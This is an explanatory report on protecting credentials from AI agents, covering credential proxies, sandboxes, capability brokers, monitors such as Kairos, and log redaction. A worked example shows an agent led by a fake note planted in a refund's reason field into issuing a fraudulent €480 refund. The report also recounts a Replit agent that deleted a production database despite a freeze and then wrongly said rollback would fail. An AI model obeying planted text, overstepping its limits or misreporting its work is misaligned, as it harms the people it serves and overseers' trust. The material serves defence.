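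The usual remedy is a sandbox, and fnox includes an optional one. When it is on, the agent can connect only to the proxy and cannot read fnox's files or a list of common credential folders. If the sandbox can't start, fnox exits before it fetches any secret. The agent can still read everything else on the disk, including most of the home directory, so a key in an unusual place is exposed unless the user adds that place to the list. On a Mac, the agent can also still reach the system's password store. The sandbox is not available on Windows.

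The agent needs to write to its project folder, so it could leave a file there that the developer later runs outside the sandbox. To reduce this risk, fnox makes git's hooks (scripts that git runs automatically) read-only, but it cannot protect every file that a developer might run.

Running the proxy on a separate machine gives stronger protection. Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* argues that putting the agent and the proxy in two containers on one computer doesn't separate them enough. Containers share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so a single kernel flaw could let an agent break into the proxy's container. The technical point is sound, though Infisical has an interest in this advice because it makes secrets-management software and a proxy designed to run on its own host. Docker's microVMs each have their own kernel, so they isolate the agent better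 than containers do, but less than a separate machine would.

### Traffic that goes around the proxy

Bypassing the proxy does not by itself expose a key, because the program has only the surrogate to send. However, the agent may then reach another source of real credentials, such as the internal cloud addresses that Kenney and colleagues probed. fnox blocks connections to these and other private addresses unless the user allows them, but only for requests that pass through it.

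*Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) rates bypass, in which an agent reaches a service without going through the proxy, as a high-severity threat. In one scenario, the agent takes a key from another application's settings or memory on the same computer and calls the service directly. The proxy can't apply its rules to that call or record it. Kenneth Hartman, who works at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wrote the document as a draft for the body that develops internet standards.

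Companies faced a similar problem with the proxies that control employees' use of cloud services. Hartman concludes from this that the owner should enforce the route in the network, because a compromised agent will not follow it voluntarily. A firewall, for example, can prevent the agent's machine from reaching the payment service directly. The owner can also compare the payment service's access records with the proxy's. A call that appears only in the service's records came from someone using a credential outside the proxy.

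Unlike fnox, Varlock by default forwards requests to hosts that have no rule, without adding a credential. The proxy described in Infisical's *Security & Architecture* does the same, because agents often need to read documentation or install packages without logging in. Requests to other programs on the agent's own machine bypass Infisical's proxy. For an isolated setup, fnox's documentation recommends sending a request from the agent's environment without using the proxy and confirming that it fails.

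### Host rules that are too wide

Host binding sends the real key to every host that matches the rule, so all of those hosts must be trustworthy. fnox lets a user write a pattern such as `*.s3.example.com`, where the asterisk stands for any single name. Hosting companies often give each customer such a subdomain, and one of those customers could be an attacker. fnox rejects patterns as broad as `*.com`, and its documentation advises using an asterisk only for domains the user controls or fully trusts.

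An attacker might instead leave the rule alone and change the address that an approved name resolves to. fnox and Varlock check the server's certificate before substituting the key, so an impostor without a valid certificate for that name does not receive the key. fnox also checks every address the name resolves to and connects only to addresses it has checked, which prevents an attacker from using DNS rebinding to send a request to a service on the private network.

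Permissions to read stored secrets can also be too broad. In Infisical's system, one permission lets an agent use a credential through the proxy, and another lets it read the credential's value. If an agent needs to read an ordinary setting and its owner grants read access to the whole folder, the agent can also read any keys in that folder that the proxy is supposed to withhold.

### Credentials in replies

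An approved service can return a real credential to the agent, as happens in Infisical's product demonstration *How Agent Vault Works*. Claude Code holds only a placeholder and sends a request to an echo service, which returns the placeholder. The presenter then repeats the request through Agent Vault, Infisical's open-source credential proxy, with the echo service as an approved destination, and the reply contains the real credential.

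The setup was only a demonstration, which Infisical offers as proof that the substitution works. The reply to Claude's own request contained the real value, even though the article states that only the placeholder "ever lived in Claude". The negative controls in the Corvic experiments could not have revealed this problem, because none of their echo services was an approved destination.

Ordinary services rarely echo credentials in their replies. Varlock, like fnox, filters out any that appear, but it checks only uncompressed text replies of up to 2 MB. It also skips partial downloads and misses keys that the service has shortened or encoded differently. The agent's software can influence whether the service compresses a reply, and so whether Varlock checks it. Varlock's developers therefore treat the filter as an extra layer of defence. They advise users to assume that an agent can recover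 any key bound to a host that echoes it, and to bind keys only to hosts they trust not to echo them.

A real key is more likely to get back to the agent if the proxy replaces placeholders in many parts of a request. Infisical's Agent Vault can replace a placeholder wherever it appears, so the proxy doesn't have to know how each service expects to receive a key. But the proxy may then write the key into text that the agent can later read, as with the support ticket described earlier. fnox limits each rule to one header or one parameter in the web address and never changes the body of a request. Its documentation recommends a header where the service accepts one, because servers often write web addresses to their logs and repeat them in redirects.

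Filters that search for known keys also miss any new token that a service issues in its reply. fnox avoids this for some services by obtaining a temporary credential itself, which it calls a lease. The agent holds a surrogate, and fnox replaces it with the temporary credential and filters that credential out of replies. After renewing a lease, fnox still filters out the old value. However, if a lease depends on the user's own script, and that script takes a long-lived key from the environment in which the user started fnox, the agent may inherit the variable that contains the key.

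Hartman would deliberately give the agent a real but short-lived credential. In his preferred design, a broker uses the long-lived key to obtain a narrowly scoped token that lasts for seconds or minutes, and the agent uses that token to call the service directly. This avoids the delay of sending every request through a proxy, and a proxy failure doesn't stop the agent's work. The agent's software also signs each request with a private key created for the purpose, a method called DPoP, so a stolen token is useless without the key. An attacker who takes both can still use them until the token expires.

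Anthropic's objection to narrowly scoped tokens applies here too, but it is stronger for some services than for others. If the payment service could issue a token that expires after one minute and only allows reading refunds, giving it to the refund agent would add little risk. Many services cannot issue such tokens, and Hartman also falls back on a proxy for those.

### Software that the proxy cannot handle

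Some software cannot work through these proxies. fnox and Varlock handle intercepted requests only in HTTP/1.1, an older version of the web's protocol. Most programs switch to it automatically, but gRPC, which servers often use to communicate with each other, requires a newer version. On hosts with a credential rule, Varlock also can't handle WebSockets, which keep a two-way connection open. A program with its own list of trusted certificate authorities may reject the proxy's certificate. Most databases use their own protocols, so a proxy built for web requests cannot add a password to those connections.

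In each case, the login fails and the key stays safe. But with customers waiting for refunds, the engineer may be tempted by the quickest repair, which is to put the real key in the agent's environment. According to Infisical's documentation, an owner can allow this by giving the agent read access to specific secrets. A misconfigured connection like the one to FRED creates the same temptation.

Hartman treats this kind of pressure as a threat in itself, because organisations under strain create undocumented ways around their controls. He proposes an official emergency procedure that requires two people, leaves a record, expires after 30 minutes by default and leads to a review. fnox handles a missing key more simply. The agent can request the key, and the user enters it on a page that the proxy displays, so it never has to pass through the chat.

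### One place that holds many keys

Moving keys out of the agents' files and into a proxy makes the proxy a more valuable target. Infisical's proxy needs permission to read every secret used by the services its agents call, and its ready-made role can read all secret values across a project. Infisical recommends a custom role for owners who want tighter limits, and running the proxy on a separate host that only the agents' machines can reach.

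Hartman lists eleven threats in the draft and rates only one as critical, a takeover of the component that delivers credentials. He proposes splitting the broker into one part that only decides whether to grant requests and another that only handles credentials. An attacker who controls the second part could still intercept a key while the broker is using it, and Hartman accepts that his preferred design cannot remove this risk.

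Attackers have already exploited a proxy of this type. LiteLLM routes companies' requests to many AI providers and holds the keys for those providers. *Security Update*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaffer, describes a flaw in the code that checks the key in an incoming request. Someone without a valid key could send a specially written authorization header that reached the database as part of a command, which is the SQL injection attack described earlier. The company learned of the flaw through its reward programme for security researchers and released a fix.

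CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)* (2026), a public vulnerability record, reproduces a US government entry dated 8 May that lists the flaw as exploited and warns of unauthorised access to "the proxy and the credentials it manages". A credential proxy has to process requests from programs that may be hostile, even though it does not follow instructions in the text it handles, as a language model might. An ordinary programming error in the proxy can therefore put many keys at risk at once.

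Hartman cites an earlier attack on LiteLLM to show the danger of concentrating keys. In March 2026 attackers added credential-stealing code to two published versions of the company's software, which were available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). Hartman reports an estimate that the whole campaign stole more than 300 GB of credentials. The attack is weaker evidence about proxies than he suggests, because the code collected credentials from any machine that ran an affected version, and customers who used LiteLLM's official proxy image were not affected.

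Hosting platforms collect keys in a similar way. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, also runs Spaces, where users publish applications and store the keys those applications need. SecurityWeek's *Secrets Exposed in Hugging Face Hack* reports that the company detected unauthorised access to Spaces in 2024 and that an intruder may have reached some of these secrets. Hugging Face revoked the tokens among them, notified the affected users and recommended replacing any keys stored there. Kenney and colleagues note that the incident does not establish that the intruder took or used every secret, and that no language model disclosed anything. Users had to treat their keys as compromised because someone had broken into the platform that stored them.

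Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July 2026 intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. A malicious dataset ran code on one of the company's data-processing workers. The attacker then gained control of the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. An attacker who can move from a worker to its host could also reach a credential proxy on that host, which supports Infisical's advice to run the proxy on a separate machine.

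The healthcare company created another concentrated target when it used an AI agent to carry out its audit. That agent can log in to all nine machines, and *Caging the Agents* acknowledges that this makes it the most valuable target in the fleet. The company limits the agent's cloud permissions and records its actions in logs that the agent cannot alter. Those logs would help an investigator after an attack, but the agent still reads files that might contain planted instructions. The paper suggests using conventional automated scanners instead, which could search for exposed keys without the risk of prompt injection.

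## What an agent can do with a credential it cannot read

A proxy that never leaks a key still uses it whenever the agent sends a permitted request. In the earlier example, the proxy's rule only let the refund agent look up refunds. Suppose the agent finds the cause, and the engineer now wants it to resend the failed refunds. The engineer changes the rule to also accept POST requests to the refunds path.

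One line in the logs comes from a customer who has recently bought a phone for €480. This customer asked for a refund on a €6 cable and typed a fake note from the shop's finance team into the "reason" box, formatted so that the refund program would fail and log it. The note lists the payment for the phone among those to refund. The agent takes the note for a real one and sends this request, with the amount in cents:

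```
POST /v1/refunds HTTP/1.1
Host: api.payments.example
Authorization: Bearer surrogate_b7e1c94f20

{"payment": "pay_8841", "amount": 48000, "currency": "eur"}
```

The host, method, path and header all match the rule, so the proxy substitutes the shop's real key. The payment service receives a valid request and pays out €480, and the customer keeps the phone. Nobody has stolen a credential, and this refund differs from the genuine ones in the same batch only in its payment number and amount.

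A program is called a confused deputy when an outsider gets it to use its authority in this way. The computer scientist Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988, using the example of a compiler that had permission to write in the directory that held a company's billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. At the shop, both the agent and the proxy are confused deputies, the proxy because it uses the key for any request that fits its rule.

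This is why two of the scores Kenney and colleagues assigned by expert judgement stayed high after they moved the key out of the agent's reach. The score for a connection with too many permissions fell from 20 to 15, and the score for indirect prompt injection fell from 25 to 12. A vault does not change which actions the payment service allows with the key. Hiding the key reduces neither the likelihood of the phone refund attack nor the loss from it. The fall in the injection score must therefore come from other attacks, which use planted text to obtain the key itself.

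### Harm done with valid access

An agent can misuse valid access without any attacker. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform builds software from users' descriptions. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a freeze on all changes, and the agent had explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval, but evidently neither was enforced by a technical barrier. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data himself. According to The Stack, Replit's own quick-start guide described a rollback that also reversed database changes.

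A credential proxy would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent needed only a working connection to the database, which a proxy provides. A read-only credential, or one for a separate test database, would have prevented it. Replit chose the second remedy. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the platform would automatically separate development databases from production ones. He also announced better rollback and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

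In October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of the company's own AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. In June an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who he worked with. In September they approached a colleague who was looking for a new job, put him through several rounds of fake interviews and sent him a coding test that contained malware.

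On 20 October the attackers used this second engineer's computer, together with the internal AI tool, to gain control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transactions for the wallets. Within four minutes they emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP, then moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

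A proxy on a separate machine might have kept the attackers from copying those credentials. It probably would not have stopped the theft, because the attackers controlled the developers' systems and could have sent requests through the proxy from there. The signing service resembled a credential proxy. Such a service normally keeps the private keys and signs what an authorised caller submits, so a thief with valid access can move money without seeing a key. Limits inside the service on the size, rate or destination of transfers would have been a more direct defence against that last step, moving the money.

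### Replaying a surrogate

A stolen surrogate still works for any program that can reach the proxy, such as a malicious software package the agent installed or another agent on the same network. An attacker who records a whole request might also resend it. This does no harm if the request only looks something up, but a repeated refund could pay the customer twice unless the payment service recognises the duplicate.

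The defence is to bind the surrogate to something the thief lacks, most simply the session. Each time the agent starts, fnox creates a new surrogate and a new proxy password, so a copy from an earlier session is useless. This doesn't help against a program inside the current session, which can read both values from the environment.

A proxy on the same computer can bind the surrogate to a process instead. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a credential broker that accepts requests only over a Unix domain socket, a local connection that the operating system manages. The broker gets the identity of the connecting process from the operating system, so a program cannot simply identify itself as the agent.

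The third possibility is to bind the surrogate to a private key, using DPoP as in Hartman's design. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design paper from the network company Cloudflare, puts the signing key in the harness, so the model never receives it. Silverlock also points out that a DPoP signature covers a request's method and address, but not its query parameters or body. Someone who altered the refund request after the harness had signed it could therefore change the amount without invalidating the signature. To prevent this, Silverlock proposes that the harness finalise the complete request, check it against the rules and send it unchanged.

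Binding a token to an identity is only as strong as the protection of that identity. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a broker that ties each token to a workload identity, a cryptographic identity for a running program. A stolen token failed when another program presented it. As they expected, it worked when the attacker could also present the victim's workload identity. No form of binding would stop the phone refund, because the request came from the right agent, in the right session, with the right key.

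### Delegating less authority

Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells access control for agents. They propose a strict standard under which an agent must not be able to exceed the authority someone delegated to it, even if an attacker controls everything the model writes. They compared four threats across three popular agent-building frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and the authorisation rules of MCP. The table adds an example from the shop for each threat.

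| Threat | Example at the shop | Defaults of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP's authorisation rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | Planted text makes the agent issue a refund with its own valid authority | Do not prevent it | Do not prevent it |
| Token theft and replay | An intruder copies the agent's token and uses it elsewhere | Do not prevent it | Partly prevent it |
| Privilege escalation | Planted text makes the agent use a tool outside its task | Do not prevent it | Do not prevent it |
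| Compromised sub-agent | An attacker takes over a helper that formats reports but also holds the refund token | Do not prevent it | Do not prevent it |

MCP does better on replay because each of its tokens names the one server that may accept it. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, using a scripted agent. They read the relevant code in CrewAI and AutoGen, and relied on the July 2026 version of the specification for MCP. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, so the main lesson for developers is that they have to add one. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite a separate audit by Mellafe Zuvic that supports this. It found that LangGraph, another framework called LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for agents do not by default recheck a model's call against the actual values in it, such as the amount of a refund.

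Their own broker makes authority shrink each time one agent passes work to another:

```
sub-agent's authority ⊆ agent's authority ⊆ engineer's authority
```

An engineer might give a main agent a token for looking up and issuing refunds. If that agent asks a helper to summarise one customer's refunds, a broker issues the helper a new, short-lived token that can only look up refunds for that customer. The broker signs the conditions in each token with its own secret, so the helper cannot remove them. Before every tool call, the broker checks the signature, whether anyone has revoked the token, whether the right program is presenting it, and whether the call meets the conditions. The decision involves no model and takes about 2.6 microseconds.

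The broker blocked all four threats in the paper's tests. It also withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when the agents shared one ordinary bearer token. The 1.5 average depends on how small the simulated tasks were, because the sub-agent could do exactly what its task required. The paper emphasises the more general result that the damage no longer grows with the size of the system. The broker has not yet been tested with a live model or inside the frameworks the paper examines.

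The broker prevents many confused-deputy attacks by stopping an agent from acting outside its task. But if the task is to resend refunds and the token permits any refund, the phone refund meets every condition. To block it, the engineer would have to write a tighter condition, such as a list of the payments the task covers.

### CapSeal's typed requests

Researchers at the City University of Hong Kong and Beijing Foreign Studies University built CapSeal, a research prototype that narrows the agent's authority further. They object to a general proxy because it authenticates almost any request the agent writes. In CapSeal, the agent first registers with the broker and requests a capability, which is permission for one kind of action with one named secret. The broker checks the request against its policy and can grant it, refuse it or require additional approval. If the broker grants it, the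 agent receives a handle, which works as a surrogate for that action alone.

A capability for a web request specifies the method, the host, the path and the form of the body. For the shop's refunds, it might look like this in simplified notation:

```
secret = PAYMENT_KEY
method = POST
host   = api.payments.example
path   = /v1/refunds
body   = { payment: text, amount: whole number, currency: "eur" }
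```

When the agent uses the handle, the broker checks the destination, the size of the request and its headers, and rejects any authorization header the agent has added. It then checks the body against the schema, which defines the body's permitted form. A body with an extra field, such as one that redirects the money to another account, would fail. The broker adds the key and sends the request only after these checks.

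A schema does little to check whether values are right. CapSeal uses the JSON Type Definition standard, which can require the amount to be a whole number but can cap it only crudely, through a number type with a small range. The phone refund has the correct form, so the schema would accept it. The broker would have to enforce a €50 limit through its separate policy.

Each capability also has an expiry time and a quota of calls. To prevent replay, every call carries a sequence number that must increase, a random value that the agent may use only once, and a timestamp accurate to the millisecond. If someone recorded a refund request and sent it again, the broker would reject it. A quota of 20 calls would limit the number of bad refunds to 20, but not their size.

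CapSeal is stricter about SSH. Docker's product lets programs in the agent's environment request signatures from the developer's SSH keys. An agent with that access can log in wherever the keys work and run any command there. CapSeal's broker therefore logs in and runs the command itself. The capability names the host and the user, fixes the beginning of the command, and limits the number of arguments and the length of the output (three arguments and 2,048 bytes in the paper's example). It also records the server's public key, so that an impostor server with the same name fails the check. The drawback is that workflows built on the usual SSH arrangement need to change.

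Jin and colleagues used fixed prompts and scripted runs to compare CapSeal with two setups that gave the agent the secret directly. When the prompt asked for the key to a web service, the other two setups revealed it every time and CapSeal never did. With SSH keys, none of the three leaked anything. The web result confirms that the broker withholds the key, but it is weak evidence of how often a model that held a key would reveal it in ordinary work.

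The CapSeal evaluation also included prompts that asked the agent to contact a forbidden host or path, or to run a forbidden command. The rate of unauthorised use was zero with CapSeal and with both setups without it, so this test cannot show any benefit from the additional restrictions. The test also did not cover the confused deputy at the shop, which uses an approved path at an approved host.

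The restrictions added very little delay. Across 500 requests to a local test server, CapSeal raised the median time for a web request from 0.160 to 0.309 milliseconds. It added 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command that took about 7.5 milliseconds on an already open connection. The tests did not include the network trip that a broker on another machine would add. All three setups completed every legitimate task, but the tasks were simple and known in advance. Writing a schema for every kind of request a debugging agent might need would take an engineer much longer than any delay in the broker.

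### Rules and approval for individual actions

A rule can catch the phone refund only if it checks the facts of the case. The shop could let the agent refund a payment only if an earlier approved refund of that payment failed, and then only once and for the same amount. The phone's payment has no earlier refund, so the rule would block the request. But somebody at the shop has to write the rule, and it depends on the shop's own records, which a general-purpose credential proxy doesn't have.

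Kenney and colleagues recommend making such decisions in ordinary code outside the model. The code would check each request's host, method, path and form, whose data it involves and how much, and whether the user the agent is acting for is entitled to the action. They also recommend separate credentials for reading and writing, so that the refund agent could investigate for hours without being able to pay money out.

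Silverlock proposes setting the limits once for each type of task. An administrator writes a template, such as "this task may read these three tables and post to this channel". When a task starts, the system limits it to actions permitted by the template and allowed for both the agent and the person who started the task, then applies the data owners' policies. The agent cannot extend its authority during the task.

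Under Silverlock's scheme, an agent can also lose permissions during a task. The administrator chooses events, such as reading customer records, after which the agent loses other abilities, such as contacting outside hosts. Once the refund agent had read the records, it could still report to the engineer but could no longer send an email address to a stranger's server. The system withholds the records until every component that enforces the rules has confirmed the change, which adds a delay. According to Silverlock, a broad policy will also block harmless work. The paper presents a design and does not measure the delay or how much harmless work would be blocked.

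Such rules also need maintenance. Silverlock suggests comparing templates with records of past tasks to find permissions that nobody uses and refusals that repeatedly hold up work. A person should decide on each change, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine, and a permission that the agent rarely uses may be essential in an emergency.

A person can decide cases that no rule can settle. Kenney and colleagues would require approval for transfers, deletions, publication outside the organisation, changes of privileges, bulk exports, changes to production systems and expensive calls. A working approval step would have given Lemkin a chance to stop the deletion of his database. Silverlock warns that asking a person to approve every step "creates fatigue and reflexive clicking". An engineer who has to approve each of 400 failed refunds will probably stop reading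 them carefully long before the end. It would be better to let a rule handle the refunds that match the shop's records and ask the engineer about the few that don't.

The reviewer's decision also depends on what the approval page shows. An agent that has accepted the fake note claiming to be from the finance team will describe the phone refund as one that finance requested. The page should therefore show the actual request beside the order and refund history from the shop's database, and clearly label the agent's explanation as coming from the agent.

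### Holding a request until there is more evidence

A reviewer who must decide immediately whether to allow an agent's action often has too little evidence. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can postpone the decision while the agent continues to work. In one example, an agent setting up a code repository finds an attacker's guide that tells it to install a git hook, as many legitimate guides do. Kairos puts the hook in a temporary copy of the files and lets the agent continue. When the agent next saves its changes with git, the hook runs and tries to send out a private key. Kairos blocks that request and discards the hook because of it.

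The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and everything it does to outside files or over the network passes through a monitor. It makes no difference whether an action comes from a tool call or from a script that the agent has written. The monitor applies a written policy in three steps:

1. If a rule forbids the action, the monitor refuses it.
2. The monitor checks whether the values that steer the action, such as a recipient or a web address, match values from a source that the policy trusts, for example the user's own instructions.
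3. It checks whether the destination may receive the data that the action carries.

The monitor releases an action that passes all three steps. If the action fails the second or third step, the monitor defers it to a reviewer. The reviewer can be a person, but in the tests it was a separate language model without tools. A request that would change something, such as a POST, waits at the proxy, and the agent receives a stand-in reply so that it can continue. A request for information cannot wait because the agent needs the real answer, so the reviewer has to decide immediately.

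Kairos was tested on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 prompt injection cases, mainly with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The tests also included a strict version that refused every action the policy would have deferred.

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Strict version | About the same as Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
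| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

The policy alone stopped most attacks, but refusing everything doubtful halved the agent's usefulness. Adding the reviewer restored the lost usefulness with no measurable loss of security. In runs without an attack, the policy released 83% of actions without consulting the reviewer, and the reviewer wrongly refused only one of the rest.

Each file operation took about 1.9 milliseconds longer and each web request about 1.2. Because of the reviewing model, the models processed 17.7% more text in normal runs and 33.6% more under attack. These figures exclude the wait for a human reviewer, which might be minutes or hours.

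Kairos reduced usefulness more on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent finds out what to do as it goes. Under attack, an agent completed 37.1% of these tasks with Kairos and 55.5% with no defence. Tasks that had to continue past one held action kept 90% of their usual success, and those with two or more kept 62%, because later steps often relied on something that had not happened yet. Debugging is also open-ended. The prototype can keep only one group of held actions open at a time, and a further request that changes something forces a decision on that group. A batch of doubtful refunds would therefore reach the reviewer one after another, with little time for new evidence to appear.

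The benchmarks simulate their tools, so Kairos was tested through an adapter that labelled each action with a tool name and its arguments. On a real machine, the monitor sees only files and web requests and has to work out their meaning. According to the Kairos paper, no existing benchmark contains attacks made up entirely of steps that are legitimate on their own. The phone refund comes close to being such an attack. The payment number pay_8841 is genuine. If the policy trusts the shop's database and the agent has read the number there, the monitor will treat it as trusted even though the fake note led the agent to use it. Waiting may not help either, because a refund can be followed by normal behaviour.

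Hempel and colleagues also tried an automated attacker that rewrote its planted text over six rounds to get past the defence. It succeeded in 8.8% of cases, compared with 52.4% without the defence. The successful attacks were on tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, so the reviewer treated the document's instructions as the user's own. An engineer sets this type of task by telling an agent to resend any refunds that the logs show as failed.

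## Removing secrets from logs and tool output

Even with a credential proxy, the refund program's access token is still in the shop's logs. Log sanitisation has to remove it and also cover the output of the agent's own tools, because they can print secrets.

### How secrets get into logs

*Keeping Secrets Out of Logs* (2024), a talk by a security engineer who interviewed about a dozen others, describes six common causes. The simplest is a developer who prints a session cookie while testing and forgets to delete the statement. Whole requests and responses, which the Home Office warns about, can also get into a log indirectly. When a call to an outside service fails, the client library may attach the request's settings and the full response to the error. A program that logs the error then logs those too, including the authorization header. The token in the shop's log line could have got there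 this way.

Secrets can also reach the log when an engineer who needs more detail switches the live system to debug output, which activates log statements that nobody meant to run in production. Some secrets are part of an ordinary value, such as a login link, which a web server records along with every other address it serves. Error-monitoring services may collect the values of a program's variables when it fails, so a database password can appear on a dashboard even if the developer kept it out of the log. Finally, users sometimes type passwords into the username box, and the system can then log them as usernames.

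*Towards Secure Logging* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 101 security problems in the logging code of 63 open-source projects. In 43 cases, redaction was missing or faulty. Another 38 cases exposed credentials, configuration or personal data directly, 13 involved unsafe storage or settings, and 7 involved error messages. Some projects had redaction that didn't work. Apache Hive, a database tool, redacted each query only after logging it. Apache Kafka, which passes messages between programs, logged any setting it didn't recognise along with its value, so if someone misspelled the name of a password setting, the password appeared in full.

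Agents also produce traces, which are logs of their prompts, tool calls and results. *Secrets Redaction in Coding Agent Traces*, a documentation page from the agent-monitoring software company LangWatch, says that traces carry live credentials. Its examples include a key that a user pasted into a prompt, a settings file that a tool read, and a database connection string in an error report.

### Secrets printed by agent skills

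A skill is a package that adds an ability to an agent. It combines written instructions for the model with scripts that the agent runs, often with access to the user's keys and files. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied a random sample of 17,022 skills from SkillsMP, a large marketplace that listed 170,226 on 12 February 2026.

The researchers first searched the sample for terms and key formats associated with credentials, then looked for places where a skill might send, print or save credentials. This left 3,156 candidates. They ran each candidate with Claude Code in a sandbox containing mock credentials, which had a marker unique to that skill so that they could trace any leaked copy. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times with instructions planted in the material it processed. Three researchers then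 reviewed the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and cleared 907 whose use of credentials was declared and necessary.

The other 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 security issues between them. The researchers judged 83 of these skills to be malicious and 437 to be merely careless. The careless skills accounted for 1,371 issues, as follows:

| Type of issue in careless skills | Issues | Share |
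|---|---|---|
| Printing or logging sensitive values | 1,007 | 73.5% |
| Writing credentials into the skill's own files | 249 | 18.2% |
| Passing credentials insecurely, for example in command-line arguments | 110 | 8.0% |
| Leaving credentials in temporary files, command history and similar places | 5 | 0.4% |

Printing a secret is riskier when an agent runs a script than when a developer runs it by hand. In the developer's case, a debug message appears only in their terminal, but an agent framework captures the output and adds it to the model's context so that the model can work out what to do next. Anyone who can question the agent, or plant text that it reads, may then be able to get the secret. One skill for Google's office software printed both its access token and the refresh token used to obtain new ones. Chen and colleagues confirmed the leak with planted instructions.

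With a credential proxy, a skill that printed its stored key would print only the surrogate token, but a skill that performed its own Google login could still print the new token it received.

The 3.1% figure comes from one marketplace and is probably an underestimate. The initial search could miss credentials with unusual names, the detailed code analysis covered only Python and JavaScript, and each sandbox run lasted at most two minutes. However, not every affected skill leaks in ordinary use. Of the 437 careless skills, 237 leaked reliably only when the researchers planted instructions.

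### Methods that act before the log is written

The surest method is not to log the secret at all. The refund program could record the error code and the refund's number, and leave out the request's headers. This works even if the secret has an unusual format or encoding, because the secret never enters the log. It fails when developers log something without knowing that it contains a secret, such as an error object that includes a copy of the whole request.

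A language model could review the code for such mistakes. Yuan and colleagues tested eight models, which put between 12.9% and 52.5% of the known problems in the right category, depending on the model and how much information it received. Most of these models were small or are now old, so current ones would probably do better.

A programmer can also store each secret in a special type of object that refuses to print itself. In Python, a minimal version looks like this:

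```
class Secret:
    def __init__(self, value):
        self._value = value
    def __repr__(self):
        return "[redacted]"
    def reveal(self):
        return self._value
```

If the program logs this object, or a larger object that contains it, the log normally shows only "[redacted]". To use the secret, the programmer has to call `reveal()`, which is easy to find when reviewing the code. *Keeping Secrets Out of Logs* recommends a stricter version that allows one read and raises an error on the second. Neither version protects the copy that the program must make to use the secret. Once the refund program puts its token into an authorization header, the header is ordinary text, and an error object can carry it into the log.

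A list of sensitive fields can catch that copy. Just before writing a line, the logging software redacts the value of any field whose name is on the list. The method works for secrets of any format, and in the speaker's experience it took less than 1% of the program's running time. But it misses fields whose names aren't on the list. The shop's log line calls its field `auth`, so a list containing only `authorization` and `password` would leave the token in place. The method also needs structured logs, in which every value has a name, and cannot find a password in the middle of a sentence.

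### Methods that search the text

**Known key formats.** A scanner can search for prefixes such as GitHub's "ghp_" with a regular expression, which describes a text pattern. For example, `ghp_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}` matches that prefix followed by 36 letters or digits. This method is fast and makes few mistakes on distinctive formats, but most secrets don't have one. In *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (2025), only about 7% of 4,583 labelled credentials were in the predefined pattern category. The shop's token is from a small payment company, so a scanner would probably not have a rule for its "pt_" prefix. It might still catch the token with a general rule for whatever follows the word "Bearer".

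A secret scanner can miss a key in a format it recognises because of the character that follows the key. Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, generated keys from scanners' own rules and placed them in different surroundings. Version 8.21.2 of Gitleaks, a popular scanner, found keys followed by a quotation mark, a space or the end of the line. For six of the nine key types it could detect, it missed the same key before a comma, a closing bracket or an ampersand. Web addresses use ampersands to separate parameters, so Gitleaks would miss a key of those types in `?key=SECRET&next=1`, a common pattern in logs.

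Mishra's own scanner instead missed keys that ended in a hyphen, including one in 64 keys for the email service SendGrid. A third scanner, TruffleHog, worked regardless of the surrounding characters but recognised only six of the ten key types when each key appeared alone. For example, it reported an AWS key identifier only if the matching secret key was nearby. All three tests used program code rather than logs.

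**Randomness.** Scanners also look for strings that seem random, usually by calculating their Shannon entropy:

```
H = −Σ p(c) × log2 p(c)
```

Here *p(c)* is the share of the string's characters that are *c*. The sum covers each different character, and the result is high when a string has many different characters and few repeats. The shop's token, `pt_7Qm2vX9tLc4R`, scores 3.77. Gitleaks uses a minimum of 3.5 for secrets without a known format, which the token exceeds. The harmless error code `account_closed` scores 3.32, not much lower, and Nora Byrne's email address scores 3.70. A six-character password cannot score above 2.58, however random it is.

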